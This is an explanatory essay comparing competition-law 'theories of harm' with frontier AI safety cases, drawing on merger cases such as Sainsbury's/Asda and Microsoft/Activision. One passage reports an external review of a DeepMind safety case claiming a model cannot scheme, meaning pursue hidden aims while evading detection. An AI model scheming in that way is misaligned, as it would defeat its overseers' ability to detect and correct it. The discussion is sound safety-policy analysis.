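# Theories of harm as a structure for frontier AI safety cases

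## What are a theory of harm, a safety case and a threat model?

A theory of harm is a hypothesis about how a merger, a company's conduct or some feature of a market would leave customers worse off. Competition authorities, the public bodies that protect rivalry between firms, state these hypotheses early in an investigation and then test them against evidence. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem when they want to show that a new model will not cause serious harm. They can write a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough, and threat models, which describe how a system could lead to harm. The question is whether writing arguments about AI risk as theories of harm would make them easier to refute and easier for outsiders to challenge.

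### Competition authorities and theories of harm

Firms compete when they try to win customers from each other by offering a better deal. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), an independent government department, has the main responsibility for protecting competition. It reviews mergers, because a firm can avoid competing with a rival by buying it. It enforces legal bans on collusion and on abuse of a dominant position, such as when a firm uses its great market power to shut out competitors. It also runs market investigations, in which it examines how a whole market works and may issue orders that bind the firms in it, even if none of them broke the law.

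The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) define a theory of harm as "a hypothesis about how the process of rivalry could be harmed" by a merger. The comparison is always with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the merger. The Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, gave a similar definition in its *Guidelines for market investigations* (2013) and added that the term implies no prejudgement. The CMA inherited those guidelines and kept the caveat in the guidance that replaced them (CMA, 2026). "Theory" here means a conjecture that the authority tests and may revise or drop.

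The proposed merger of Sainsbury's and Asda shows how a theory of harm works. In April 2018 Sainsbury's and Walmart, which then owned Asda, announced a plan to combine the second and third largest grocers in the country. Before such a merger, a Sainsbury's store that raises its prices loses some shoppers, and the profit on their shopping, to a nearby Asda. After the merger the same owner receives that profit, so a price rise or a cut in service costs the owner less. This is a complete theory of harm because it identifies the people who would suffer (shoppers), the route (lost rivalry between two chains) and the counterfactual (two chains that stay under separate ownership). It also depends on checkable facts, such as whether shoppers really treat the two chains as alternatives. For the CMA's *Anticipated merger between J Sainsbury PLC and Asda Group Ltd* (2019), interviewers asked some 20,500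 customers questions of this kind as they left the stores. The CMA found that the theory held for supermarkets at national level and, on a separate local assessment, in 537 areas, and it prohibited the deal. It also examined whether the merger would harm people buying clothing or toys, but found no substantial loss of competition there.

### Frontier AI and safety cases

A frontier AI model is, roughly, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of this kind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) instead defines the term by dangerous capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm. That keeps regulation close to its purpose, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define the frontier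 by novel and broad capabilities. Their definition has an advantage for comparing risk arguments, because it leaves the whole question of harm to the argument.

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines it similarly, as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release the system. Someone inside or outside the company reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. Other industries used safety cases before AI developers did. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics in sectors such as energy and petrochemicals argued that complying with fixed design rules did not lead companies to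 examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case requires more than compliance, because its author has to explain why the evidence as a whole shows that the outcome is acceptable.

Chemical plants offer a close parallel. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), the operator of a British site in the higher-hazard tier must write a safety report demonstrating that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences. The operator may not start building or running a new site until it has received the regulator's conclusions on the report. It must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new facts justify it.

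The operator of a plant that stores flammable gas might argue that nobody can overfill the tanks because a sensor closes the inlet valve, that detectors would catch a leak within seconds, and that the nearest houses are outside the reach of a blast. Test records and calculations would back each claim. A frontier AI developer could similarly make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm in question.

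### Threat models

A threat model of the same plant would instead describe what could go wrong and in what order, without establishing whether the danger is tolerable. For example, the sensor sticks, the tank overfills, a cloud of gas drifts to the road, a passing engine ignites it, and the blast reaches the houses. One such sequence is called a risk pathway. If the engineers add estimates of how often sensors stick and how many people the blast would kill, they have a risk model.

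The terminology is less consistent in AI. Chin (2025) writes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that "threat modelling" implies an actor who intends harm, while some AI risks have no clear actor of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Many people use the two terms interchangeably. The broad sense, which covers accidents as well as attacks, is more useful for a comparison with competition law, because a merged supermarket can raise prices in response to changed incentives without anyone intending to harm shoppers.

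The chemical plant's safety report includes the accident scenarios, so the same author describes how the harm could happen and argues that it will not. In merger review, by contrast, the authority writes the account of harm, and the companies, who want the deal, try to rebut it.

| | Theory of harm | Safety case | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A competition authority | The developer or operator of the system | Developers, public bodies or outside researchers |
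| What it asserts | A merger, conduct or market feature would harm customers by a named route | The risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting | A system could lead to harm by certain steps |
| When the author writes it | Early in an investigation, with revisions as evidence comes in | Before a major decision such as deployment, with later updates | Often before testing or the choice of safeguards, but at no fixed point |
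| What happens if it fails | The authority drops or replaces it; if no theory survives, a merger can go ahead | The decision-maker has no good ground for approval and may stop the project | Often nothing formal; analysts revise it or turn to another pathway |

These are typical forms, and the last row varies a good deal in practice. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require the authority to prohibit operation of a chemical site where the operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient". A weak safety case for a frontier model stops a release only if the developer's own policy, or a law that covers the developer, requires that.

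### Falsifiable and contestable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. It is contestable if someone other than its author can challenge it effectively, which takes information, a right to be heard and enough time. A claim can have either property without the other. A single test could refute the plant operator's claim that the sensor closes the valve at 90 per cent full, but the family across the road cannot run that test and may never see the records. The family can dispute a campaigner's warning that something terrible will happen at the plant one day, but no number of years without an accident would prove the warning wrong. Chin finds a similar weakness in discussion of human extinction from AI, where writers mostly describe the risk vaguely and seldom trace the steps from present systems to catastrophe.

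The supermarkets had an opportunity to contest the case against them. The CMA published provisional findings in February 2019, which let the companies see its reasoning while it was still open to change. It then invited responses and held further hearings before deciding to block the deal. The number of local areas with a supermarket problem fell from 629 in the provisional findings to 537 in the final ones. The CMA attributes the change to updated data and methods, so it is hard to know how much the companies' objections contributed.

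Outsiders have done something comparable with an AI safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, which means to pursue hidden aims while evading detection. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers identified an unstated premise that an AI with the wrong aims would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause harm in deployment. Their counter-examples included the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. A single accepted change had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight, without any stealth. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established the premise.

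They could make this challenge from public information because the premise was about the world in general. To challenge one of DeepMind's test results, they would have needed the model itself, or at least the records of the test. The outage was an accident, so it shows that severe harm does not require great stealth, but it is weak evidence of how likely any AI model is to cause such harm. Even so, a gap in the argument can be enough to undermine a safety case, because of the burden of proof.

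### Burden and standard of proof

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't meet that standard.

In merger review, the authority bears the burden of proof. One theory in the supermarket case was that a larger buyer would squeeze its suppliers until they invested less in new products. The CMA found insufficient evidence that this was more likely than not, so it rejected the theory without the supermarkets having to prove that suppliers would keep investing. A safety case starts from the opposite default. Buhl and colleagues describe an assumption that the system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly otherwise. DeepMind's reviewers therefore only had to show that a premise lacked support. They did not have to show that harm was likely, as the CMA had to.

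The standard of proof can change while the burden of proof stays the same. In a first-phase review, the CMA asks whether there is a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition. A probability well under 50 per cent can meet that test as long as it is more than fanciful. After an in-depth second phase, the test is whether such a loss is more likely than not, known as the balance of probabilities. If investigators put the chance at 30 per cent throughout, they could refer the merger for in-depth investigation but would have to clear it at the end. The CMA applies the standard to its overall conclusion, so it need not prove every step of a theory separately.

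Frontier AI safety cases have no comparably settled standard of proof. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case in which risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. That threshold is part of the claim, not a standard of proof. A regulator who accepted it would still have to decide how sure to be that the true risk is below it.

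### Why the answer is not obvious

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply theories of harm to AI in quite this way. Requiring an author to name who would be harmed, how, and what would happen without the model gives critics more specific claims to challenge. For example, it is hard to test the claim that criminals could misuse a model. It is easier to test the claim that the model would let people with no training in computer security break into systems that they cannot break into with existing tools, because an experiment could produce evidence against it.

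A safety case built on theories of harm may also inherit merger control's burden of proof, under which a merger goes ahead if every theory of harm fails. That default is tolerable when a mistake means higher grocery prices. It looks much worse for the catastrophic risks that concern Buhl and colleagues, whose examples include tens of thousands of deaths. The authority's list of theories may also be incomplete, and a harm that nobody thought to describe would go untested.

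Uncertainty about the future is a weaker objection than it seems, because merger control also requires forecasting. The CMA accepts that historical data may be missing in new and fast-moving markets. It may then rely on companies' internal documents and rivals' plans, and it holds that some uncertainty alone does not prevent a finding of harm. But the CMA can usually observe something close to the harm, such as shoppers choosing between stores. There is no comparable evidence for an unprecedented catastrophe, and most outside critics of an AI developer have no power to demand its documents.

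Safety cases are not a proven baseline either. Buhl and colleagues report that critics worry safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

A regulator could try to keep the discipline of a theory of harm while leaving the burden on the developer, by requiring the developer to both state the theories and rebut them. Chemical plant operators already do something similar when they list accident scenarios and show what they have done about each. But the developer would choose which accusations to answer, whereas Sainsbury's and Asda had to answer accusations that someone else had chosen. Much of the competition model's value may come from having someone independent choose the accusations, which a new format would not provide.

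## How does a competition authority state and test a theory of harm?

In a British market investigation, the authority suspects that some feature of a market, such as high entry costs or customers who rarely switch supplier, is holding back competition, and it must decide whether it is. The Competition Commission's 2013 guidelines explain how it used theories of harm to decide this. They no longer govern new cases, but they cover the development of a theory more fully than the guidance that replaced them.

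### From a broad suspicion to a specific claim

The Commission said it used theories of harm to help its staff understand the market and weigh the evidence on the legal question, and to tell companies which issues it would examine and what information it would want. In practice, the theories served as a research plan. For example, staff drew on the theories as they stood at the time when writing questionnaires for companies.

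The Commission first published its theories of harm in an issues statement, released in the first or second month of an investigation that typically lasted 18 months. It started from the work of the body that had referred the market to it and added possibilities of its own. In its February 2010 issues statement on local bus services, the Commission noted that many local markets seemed to have little head-to-head competition and listed possible reasons, including barriers to entry, the behaviour of suppliers and the way companies bid for contracts.

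The Commission accepted that early theories would often be broad, because it could not always tell at the outset which aspects of a market mattered. A claim that barriers to entry protect bus companies is very hard to refute, since almost every market has some barrier and the claim does not include a threshold for how high is too high. Investigators could narrow it to the claim that established operators run extra buses a few minutes ahead of any newcomer until the newcomer gives up, and then raise their fares. Timetables and fare records could show that this narrower claim is wrong. The Commission expected to narrow its theories in this way as an investigation went on, and it might also drop some and add others.

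It used an annotated issues statement to tell companies about substantial changes, which it normally published before its main hearings with them, between the fifth and ninth months. Provisional findings followed in month 11 or 12. A theory could therefore go through several public versions before the final report.

When an authority revises its theory to fit evidence, it cannot use the same evidence to confirm the theory. For example, if investigators notice a pattern in bus fares and then write a theory that predicts it, they need fresh evidence to test the theory, perhaps from another town or from documents in which the company explained its plans. Publishing each version of the theory lets outsiders see which claims the authority made before it had the data.

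The Commission did not start each case with a blank page. It found that most theories drew on five common sources of harm:

- market power that firms hold without coordinating
- barriers that stop firms from entering or expanding
- coordination between rivals
- relationships between firms at different stages of a supply chain
- customers who respond weakly to better offers

It warned that the list was not exhaustive and that one feature of a market could belong under several of these headings.

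### Choosing between explanations

Several theories can be true of the same market. High entry costs might keep the number of bus companies small, while passengers who never compare fares let those few companies charge more. In other cases, the theories were rival explanations of the same facts, and the Commission had to consider which of them, if any, best explained the outcome, since even the best explanation on a short list can be a poor one.

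Harmful and harmless conduct can look alike. The Commission's example was a firm that sells below cost, which may be trying to drive out a rival or to bring new customers into the market with an introductory offer. Both explanations fit today's price, but they imply different ways for the firm to get its money back. A firm that wants to drive out a rival needs to charge more once the rival has gone, so the plan makes little sense if the rival could easily return. An introductory offer can pay for itself with the rival still in business. Investigators can therefore look at the firm's plans and the cost of re-entering the market without waiting for the rival to fail.

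A large market share is similarly ambiguous. It may reflect weak competition, or the firm may have lower costs or a better product. The Commission looked at how shares changed over time. Competition may be weak if shares stay fixed while costs and prices move, but even a market with few firms may be competitive if shares swing back and forth as firms change their offers.

Coordination is harder to identify. Firms that charge similar prices may have reached tacit coordination, an unspoken understanding that none will undercut the others, or they may be acting independently, each knowing that a price cut would provoke its rivals. The CMA accepts in its 2026 guidance that it may be difficult to tell these apart. It examines how far a market meets three conditions: the firms can reach a coordinated outcome, each finds it worthwhile to stick to it, and competitors outside the group are unlikely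 to undermine it. For example, four petrol stations in a small town that display their prices by the road could easily settle on a common price, and each would notice a cut within the hour. But if a supermarket on the edge of town could take most of their customers by selling cheaper petrol, the third condition fails and the theory is seriously weakened.

The CMA also holds that evidence of some competition is compatible with coordination, because firms may coordinate only in some regions or on some terms, or may go back to competing for a while. This is realistic, but each allowance makes the theory harder to refute. The theory would be easier to test if the authority stated in advance how much competition, and what kind, would count against it.

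A theory can also be right about the mechanism but wrong about the overall result. The feature that worries the authority may lower firms' costs and so their prices, or it may attract new competitors who undo the harm. The CMA generally expects companies to put forward such efficiencies themselves, with verifiable evidence, which is sensible because they know more than the authority does about their own savings. It gives weight to new entry only if the entry would be timely, likely and sufficient to outweigh the harm.

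### What changed in 2026

Theories of harm are less prominent in the CMA's new guidance, which took effect on 3 February 2026 for cases that began after that date. The CMA writes mostly about "areas of concern", and says its approach "may involve considering more structured 'theories of harm'", particularly where the analysis is more rigorous, as in a market investigation. It wants to fit the depth of its work to the case. For example, if a new market is developing fast and an early answer is needed, it may concentrate on a few issues and collect only the evidence relevant to them.

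The CMA still publishes an issues statement, which now sets out its areas of concern and its first views on possible remedies. If the CMA has already published a study of the market, that study is the starting point for the theories of harm, and the CMA usually publishes no separate statement. Considering remedies early saves time, and the CMA stresses that any remedy depends on a finding of harm. But people who have spent months designing a remedy may be reluctant to conclude that the market does not need one.

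Towards the end of evidence gathering, the investigators hold an internal "state of play" discussion to compare each area of concern with the evidence and decide whether to continue, amend or remove it. They also apply the CMA's general principles for setting priorities, so they may drop a line of analysis because the evidence went against it or because it no longer seemed worth the effort. Only the first reason is evidence that the suspected harm is absent, so anyone who borrows the method should record which reason applied.

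The guidance also explains what to compare the market with, known as the counterfactual. This is harder to define than in a merger investigation, because a market investigation often concerns features that have existed for years. The CMA compares the market with a well-functioning one, meaning one that shows the main benefits of competition without being perfectly competitive. It asks how the market might look without the suspect feature. If the feature is impossible to imagine away, as when it only makes sense to have one water network in a city, the CMA considers how the market would look without the feature's effects, for example if the network's owner set prices as though a competitor might replace it. A decision about whether to release an AI model is closer to the merger case, because the release is a single act that one can imagine not happening.

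### Three layers of a theory

The British guidance explains when theories change but gives less detail on what they consist of. *In Search of the Theory of Harm in EU Consumer Law* (Esposito and Sibony, 2019) distinguishes three layers in the theories that European Union competition authorities use.

The first layer is a general view of what counts as harm, such as higher prices or less choice. This view is a value judgement set in law, and it determines which outcomes an authority should worry about. The second layer is a set of accepted explanations of how harm happens, which competition authorities have built up mostly from economics. The third layer is the scenario in a specific case, where the authority applies one or more of those explanations to particular firms and facts.

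Esposito and Sibony illustrate the layers with a margin squeeze. This can happen when a dominant company sells rivals something they need and also competes with them for customers, as in the European Commission's case against Deutsche Telekom. Suppose a company owns the only telephone network in a country. It charges other internet providers £18 a month per line and sells its own internet service for £20. A rival that matches this price has £2 left to cover its other costs, such as billing and customer service. If these come to £5 per customer, the rival loses £3 a month on each one, even if it is as efficient as the network's owner.

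In this example, the first layer is the judgement that the law should protect customers from high prices and poor choice. The second is the general account of how a margin squeeze drives out efficient rivals and leaves customers with fewer options. The third consists of the claims about this network, including the £18 line charge, the £20 retail price and the rival's £5 of other costs. The theory could fail at any layer. If the rival lost business only because it was badly run, and customers were better off as a result, there would be no harm of the relevant kind. If rivals could rent lines from a second network, the general account would not apply. If the line charge were £8, the rival would have £12 to cover its £5 of other costs, and there would be no squeeze.

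European courts scrutinise the layers differently. According to Esposito and Sibony, the courts decide what counts as harm, because that is a matter of interpreting the law. They largely leave the choice of economic explanation to the authority, so they are not well placed to correct an accepted explanation that is mistaken. They fully review the third layer, the scenario in the case, checking whether it is internally coherent and whether the evidence supports it, including whether the authority has dealt with facts that contradict its account.

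Esposito and Sibony describe the second layer as received wisdom, which can vary between countries and over time. They mention excessive pricing, where the United States and the EU take different approaches to firms with significant market power. Israel's competition authority attributes the difference to a disagreement about whether competition or enforcement better keeps prices down. The two sides could therefore agree about the prices in a case and still disagree about whether to intervene.

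The first layer is not settled either. From the 1990s the European Commission moved towards a "more economic approach", under which competition law exists to benefit consumers rather than guarantee competitors equal access to markets. *EU Competition Policy in Support of Democracy and Sustainability* (2025) argues that EU competition law has never been only about consumer welfare and that the EU's treaties place it among broader goals. On that view, a merger might be harmful even if it did not raise prices.

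Separating the layers would be useful in arguments about AI. Two people who disagree about whether a model would help criminals commit fraud may agree about what the model can do. They may instead disagree about how much extra fraud would count as serious harm, or whether criminals lack the kind of help it provides. Testing the model's abilities would not settle either disagreement.

### Does the theory come before the legal basis?

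An authority that could work out how a harm happens before choosing which law to use would have an attractive model for AI, where it is often unclear which law applies. The British markets regime works somewhat like this. The CMA begins with preliminary concerns and picks the tool that seems most effective and proportionate for dealing with them. It has three main ones:

| | Market review | Market study | Market investigation |
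|---|---|---|---|
| What the CMA asks | Are there possible competition or consumer concerns? | Is there an adverse effect on consumers? | Is there an adverse effect on competition? |
| Can it compel companies to provide information? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it impose remedies by order? | No | No | Yes |
| Time limit | None in law | 12 months | 18 months, with a possible 6 more |

The CMA can go straight to a market investigation if it meets the legal conditions. It can also skip all three and advise the government to change a law or policy.

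The same concern can fall under different laws, which affects what the authority has to prove. Suppose the four petrol stations charge identical prices and the CMA suspects coordination. In a market investigation, it can examine whether and why prices are coordinated without showing that the owners reached any understanding. To take enforcement action against the owners under the Competition Act 1998, it would have to show an agreement or a "concerted practice", a legal term for collusion that falls short of an agreement. The suspected harm to drivers is the same in both cases, but a theory that is complete for a market investigation would lack an essential element for enforcement.

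Merger control is an exception to this pattern. In a British merger investigation, the test, a substantial loss of competition, is fixed from the start, though the authority can choose its theory of harm. The United Kingdom's contribution to the OECD's *Theories of Harm for Digital Mergers* (2023), a discussion among competition authorities, describes theories of harm as a framework for applying this test against the counterfactual.

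The CMA does not limit itself to the theories in its guidelines, and some of those already rely on predictions about the distant future. One concerns a large firm that buys a start-up which might have become a competitor. The UK's note argues that this can harm competition even if the start-up was unlikely to enter the market and might have failed if it had. The threat of entry alone may have pushed the large firm to improve its products, and the merger removes that threat. The argument is reasonable, but it means critics can't refute the theory by showing that the start-up would probably have failed. They would do better to look for evidence, for example in the large firm's investment plans, that it never took the threat seriously.

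A change in EU law shows how much the legal test can matter. Until 2004, the European Commission's test for blocking a merger centred on whether it would create or strengthen a dominant position that significantly impeded competition, so much of the analysis involved defining markets and calculating market shares. This left a possible gap, because a merger in a market with only a few firms can raise prices without making any of them dominant. Since 2004, the test has been whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition, with or without dominance.

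Duso, Bernhardt and Piechucka (2024), in *The Evolution of Theories of Harm in EU Merger Control*, searched 2,953 merger decisions from 1995 to 2022 for terms associated with different theories. They found that theories about firms raising prices without coordinating became clearly more common after the legal test changed, as did theories about shutting out rivals. The new test was probably not the only cause, because the Commission also published new merger guidelines in 2004 and 2008, and economics developed throughout the period. A count of terms also shows which theories the Commission discussed, not which ones decided each case. Still, the timing suggests that authorities develop the theories that are useful under their legal test.

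Some definitions make the law part of the theory of harm. Digital Freedom Fund's *Theories of harm in competition law cases* (2020), a factsheet for people considering action against a suspected breach, defines a theory of harm as an explanation of why conduct breaks competition law "with reference to the relevant legal tests". This suits its readers, because a complaint that describes a real harm but no breach of the law will fail.

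The three layers explain most of this disagreement. An authority can often work out a causal mechanism before it chooses a legal power, as the CMA may do with the petrol stations. It cannot decide what counts as harm in the same way, because that judgement comes from the law or another statement of what the authority is meant to protect. Someone writing a theory of harm for an AI model could therefore leave open which regulator would act on it, but would have to state at the start which outcomes count as harm and to whom.

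### A worked example: withholding an input

One common theory concerns a merger between a supplier and one of its customers. The merged firm might stop supplying that customer's competitors, or supply them on worse terms, so that the competitors' customers switch to the merged firm. Competition lawyers call this input foreclosure. The CMA tests the theory by considering whether the merged firm would be able to harm its rivals in this way, whether it would have an incentive to do so, and how that would affect competition.

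Suppose a company that makes chips for video doorbells merges with a doorbell brand. A rival brand buys 100,000 of the chips a year, one for each doorbell it sells. The theory of harm is that the merged firm would refuse to sell chips to the rival.

Ability depends mainly on whether the chip maker has market power. If the rival could buy equally good chips elsewhere at a similar price, a refusal would do it little harm and the theory would fail. The authority also has to consider methods other than refusal, and the OECD note lists less obvious ones, such as making products work less well together or limiting a rival's access to data. We will assume the rival has no other source of chips and would have to stop selling doorbells without them.

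The merged firm must also gain from the refusal. It makes a profit of £20 on each of the 100,000 chips it sells the rival a year, so refusing would lose it £2 million a year. In return, it would win some of the rival's 100,000 customers and earn £50 on each. It would break even if 40 per cent of them switched, because 40,000 customers at £50 each bring in £2 million. In general, refusal is profitable only if the share of customers who switch to the merged firm is greater than the profit on a chip divided by the profit on a new customer, here 20/50.

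Now suppose a survey finds that only 15 per cent would switch to the merged firm, while the rest would choose other brands or do without. The merged firm would gain £750,000 and lose £2 million. It would be £1.25 million worse off, so the incentive step fails.

This result is fairly robust, because with 15 per cent switching the merged firm would need to earn more than about £133 on each new customer for refusal to be profitable. Investigators should still check what the £50 includes, since the true figure might be much higher if most doorbell buyers go on to pay for video storage for several years.

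Even if refusal were profitable, the authority would have to consider its effect on people who buy doorbells. If ten other brands use their own chips and compete hard, losing the rival might make little difference to prices. But if the rival was the cheapest brand and kept the others' prices down, the harm could be large. The authority would also have to consider the counterfactual, since a rival that was about to go out of business for other reasons would have disappeared even without the merger.

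A failed incentive test rules out only the theory it tested. Suppose the merged firm keeps supplying the rival but raises the price of each chip by £5. The rival passes on the increase and loses a quarter of its customers, and 15 per cent of those customers again switch to the merged firm.

| Yearly change in profit | Refuse to supply | Raise chip price by £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales lost | −£2,000,000 | −£500,000 |
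| Extra income from chips still sold | £0 | +£375,000 |
| Total for a separate chip maker | −£2,000,000 | −£125,000 |
| Doorbell customers won | +£750,000 | +£187,500 |
| Total for the merged firm | −£1,250,000 | +£62,500 |

A separate chip maker would not raise its price, because it would lose £125,000. The merged firm would, because its profit on new doorbell customers would more than cover that loss. The merger therefore creates a new incentive, which an authority that had stated only the refusal theory would have missed. However, a smaller change in the assumptions would overturn this theory than would have been needed to make the refusal theory hold. If fewer than 10 per cent of the rival's lost customers switched to the merged firm, the merged firm would also lose money by raising the price.

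## What has happened to theories of harm when they were tested?

The doorbell theory depended on a calculation about incentives. In 2023 the CMA relied on a similar calculation in its review of Microsoft's plan to buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard, and new data reversed the result while the case was still open.

### Microsoft and Call of Duty

Activision's flagship product is Call of Duty, a series of shooting games played on Microsoft's Xbox, Sony's rival PlayStation and computers. In its first-phase decision, *Anticipated acquisition by Microsoft*, the CMA observed that Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo had been the only significant suppliers of consoles for twenty years. New rivals had had little or no success, so a merger that weakened Sony could do lasting damage.

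The CMA sent the deal to an in-depth review, where it examined two theories of harm. In the console theory, Microsoft would withhold Call of Duty from PlayStation, or supply it on materially worse terms, so that players moved to Xbox. In the cloud theory, Microsoft would keep Activision's games from rival streaming services while that market was still young. These services run games on distant computers and stream them to players, who then don't need an expensive console or PC. The law firm Macfarlanes noted in *CMA presses pause on Microsoft's expansion in the gaming sector* that the CMA also took account of Microsoft's strength in operating systems and cloud infrastructure.

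On 8 February 2023 the CMA provisionally upheld both theories. It said in *Microsoft Activision deal could harm UK gamers* that Microsoft stood to gain from keeping Activision's games off PlayStation or offering them there on much worse terms. Its evidence included data on how Microsoft measured the value of its customers in the ordinary course of business, and Microsoft's history of buying games studios and making their content exclusive.

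The financial model behind this finding used a gamer's "lifetime value", the profit a company expects from a customer over the years, including from later games and subscriptions. As with the doorbells, the more each new customer is worth, the fewer need to switch for withholding to be profitable. The conclusion can therefore depend heavily on what Call of Duty players buy, which an average for all gamers may not reflect well.

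Microsoft disputed both theories in its response of 2 March 2023, calling the concerns misplaced. By then, some of the companies' outside advisers had seen the confidential version of the findings after promising to protect the information. The CMA also held separate hearings with Microsoft and Activision and published responses from others.

On 24 March, after considering new evidence alongside the old, the CMA said in its *Notice of addendum to provisional findings* (2023) that it no longer expected the merger to harm competition in consoles. Its original analysis had indicated that withholding Call of Duty would be profitable under most scenarios. With better data on what Call of Duty players bought, the CMA found that the strategy would lose Microsoft a significant amount of money under any plausible scenario.

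Sony's games business, SIE, objected that the CMA had earlier stressed weighing all the evidence together but was now relying almost exclusively on one model. A similar model had shown "strong incentives to foreclose" with the data available in February, and SIE attributed the different result to new assumptions. Sony had an interest in the outcome, but its objection has some force. The result changed from profit in most scenarios to loss in all of them, which suggests that the first result did not justify much confidence. Still, the CMA had a good reason to change the inputs, because data on what these players buy is direct evidence of what they are worth.

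An authority stated the console theory in public, tested it and dropped it. The theory could be refuted because it implied that a particular strategy would be profitable. It was refuted only after the authority had shown its reasoning to people with the knowledge and motive to attack it.

The CMA upheld the cloud theory and on 26 April prohibited the merger on that ground alone, as Macfarlanes reported in *CMA blocks Microsoft’s acquisition of Activision*. In a later submission, Microsoft tried to use the failure of the other theory against this one. It argued that the CMA had accepted its clear economic incentive to keep supplying Sony, and that this and its agreements with cloud gaming companies such as NVIDIA and Boosteroid undermined the cloud theory. The argument is weaker than it looks, because PlayStation has a large base of players whose purchases Microsoft would lose at once, whereas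 by withholding games from a small streaming service it would lose little revenue today and might prevent a serious rival from emerging.

The CMA's inquiry group reviewed the new submissions and found no reason to change its decision. Microsoft and Activision then proposed a different deal. Microsoft would not acquire the cloud rights outside the European Economic Area to Activision's existing PC and console games or to those it released in the next 15 years, the technology law society SCL reported in *CMA investigates new restructured deal by Microsoft to buy Activision* (2023). The CMA cleared this version in October 2023.

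Later events can't show whether either theory was right. The new deal removed the rights that the cloud theory was about. Microsoft had also signed an agreement to supply Call of Duty to Sony, so the game may have stayed on PlayStation because of that contract as much as because of Microsoft's incentives.

### Tetra Laval and the long chain of predictions

The console theory had one main uncertain step: whether withholding the game would be profitable. European judges considered a theory with a much longer sequence of steps in the Tetra Laval case. Tetra Laval owned Tetra Pak, the world leader in cartons for liquid food. In March 2001 it bid for Sidel, a French company that led the world in machines for making bottles from PET, a type of plastic. It acquired about 81 per cent of Sidel's shares through the bid, according to the Court of First Instance (2002), then the EU's lower court. The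 European Commission prohibited the merger that October.

The two companies shared many customers but did not compete directly, as the legal news service Mondaq explained. The Commission's main theory was that Tetra would use its power over carton customers as leverage in the neighbouring market for bottling machines. For this to happen, drinks makers would have to put more products into plastic bottles, including drinks that are sensitive to light and gas. Tetra would have to push its carton customers towards Sidel's machines, for example by selling them together with cartons. Other machine makers would then have to lose enough business for Sidel to become dominant. The Commission also argued that cartons and plastic bottles might compete more in future and that the merger would remove this potential competition.

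A chain like this can be unlikely even if every step seems likely. If each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). People who read the steps one at a time may think the whole chain is much more likely than that.

The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition in October 2002. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had raised the standard of proof by demanding "convincing evidence", but the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in February 2005. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant to a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions. Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues (2005) describe the ruling in detail in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update*, though their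 law firm had represented Tetra Laval.

The judges stressed that merger control involves predicting events rather than examining past ones. For a merger like this one, the prediction extended far into the future and depended on leveraging. The quality of the Commission's evidence was particularly important because the chains of cause and effect were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish".

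The Commission had trouble with two links in the chain. The lower court had disagreed with its forecast of how far plastic bottles would spread among sensitive drinks, and the Court of Justice let the lower court's assessment stand because it rested on material in the Commission's own decision. The Commission had also dismissed on principle Tetra's promise not to bundle its carton products with Sidel's machines. It should have considered the promise, because Sidel's dominance depended on certain behaviour by Tetra, and a promise about that behaviour might have broken the chain.

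The courts also considered whether the law would deter Tetra, since some forms of leveraging are illegal. The lower court had wanted the Commission to consider how likely the authorities were to detect and punish such conduct. The Court of Justice agreed that illegality could reduce the incentive, but thought a detailed study of every relevant legal system and its enforcement would be too speculative. An authority therefore has to take obvious safeguards into account but doesn't have to model them all.

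The courts found that the Commission had not proved its theory, not that the theory was false. A merger may well set off a chain of events that nobody can prove in advance. LawFuel (2005) quoted Paul McGeown, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, who thought the ruling effectively left the Commission unable to act in cases based only on future effects of this kind. Quack and colleagues read the ruling less broadly, as setting strict constraints but still allowing the Commission to prohibit mergers on those grounds.

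Tetra Laval was one of three prohibitions that the Court of First Instance annulled in 2002. Duso and colleagues describe another, in which the Commission had blocked the holiday company Airtours from buying its rival First Choice because it expected the remaining large firms to coordinate. The court required the Commission to show that coordination was highly probable, not merely possible. It also set out conditions for coordination to last, which are close to the three that the CMA uses today. For example, firms must be able to see what the others do and punish any that stop coordinating. The ruling made the theory more specific and easier to test. The Commission did not challenge another merger on this basis until 2008.

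Judges have also corrected the opposite mistake of abandoning a theory of harm too easily. In 2004 the Commission cleared the merger of the Sony and BMG record businesses without conditions, and in 2006 the Court of First Instance annulled the clearance because the Commission had not properly assessed the effects on competition. It would therefore be wrong to count every abandoned theory as a success for testing.

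### Which theories the Commission has discussed

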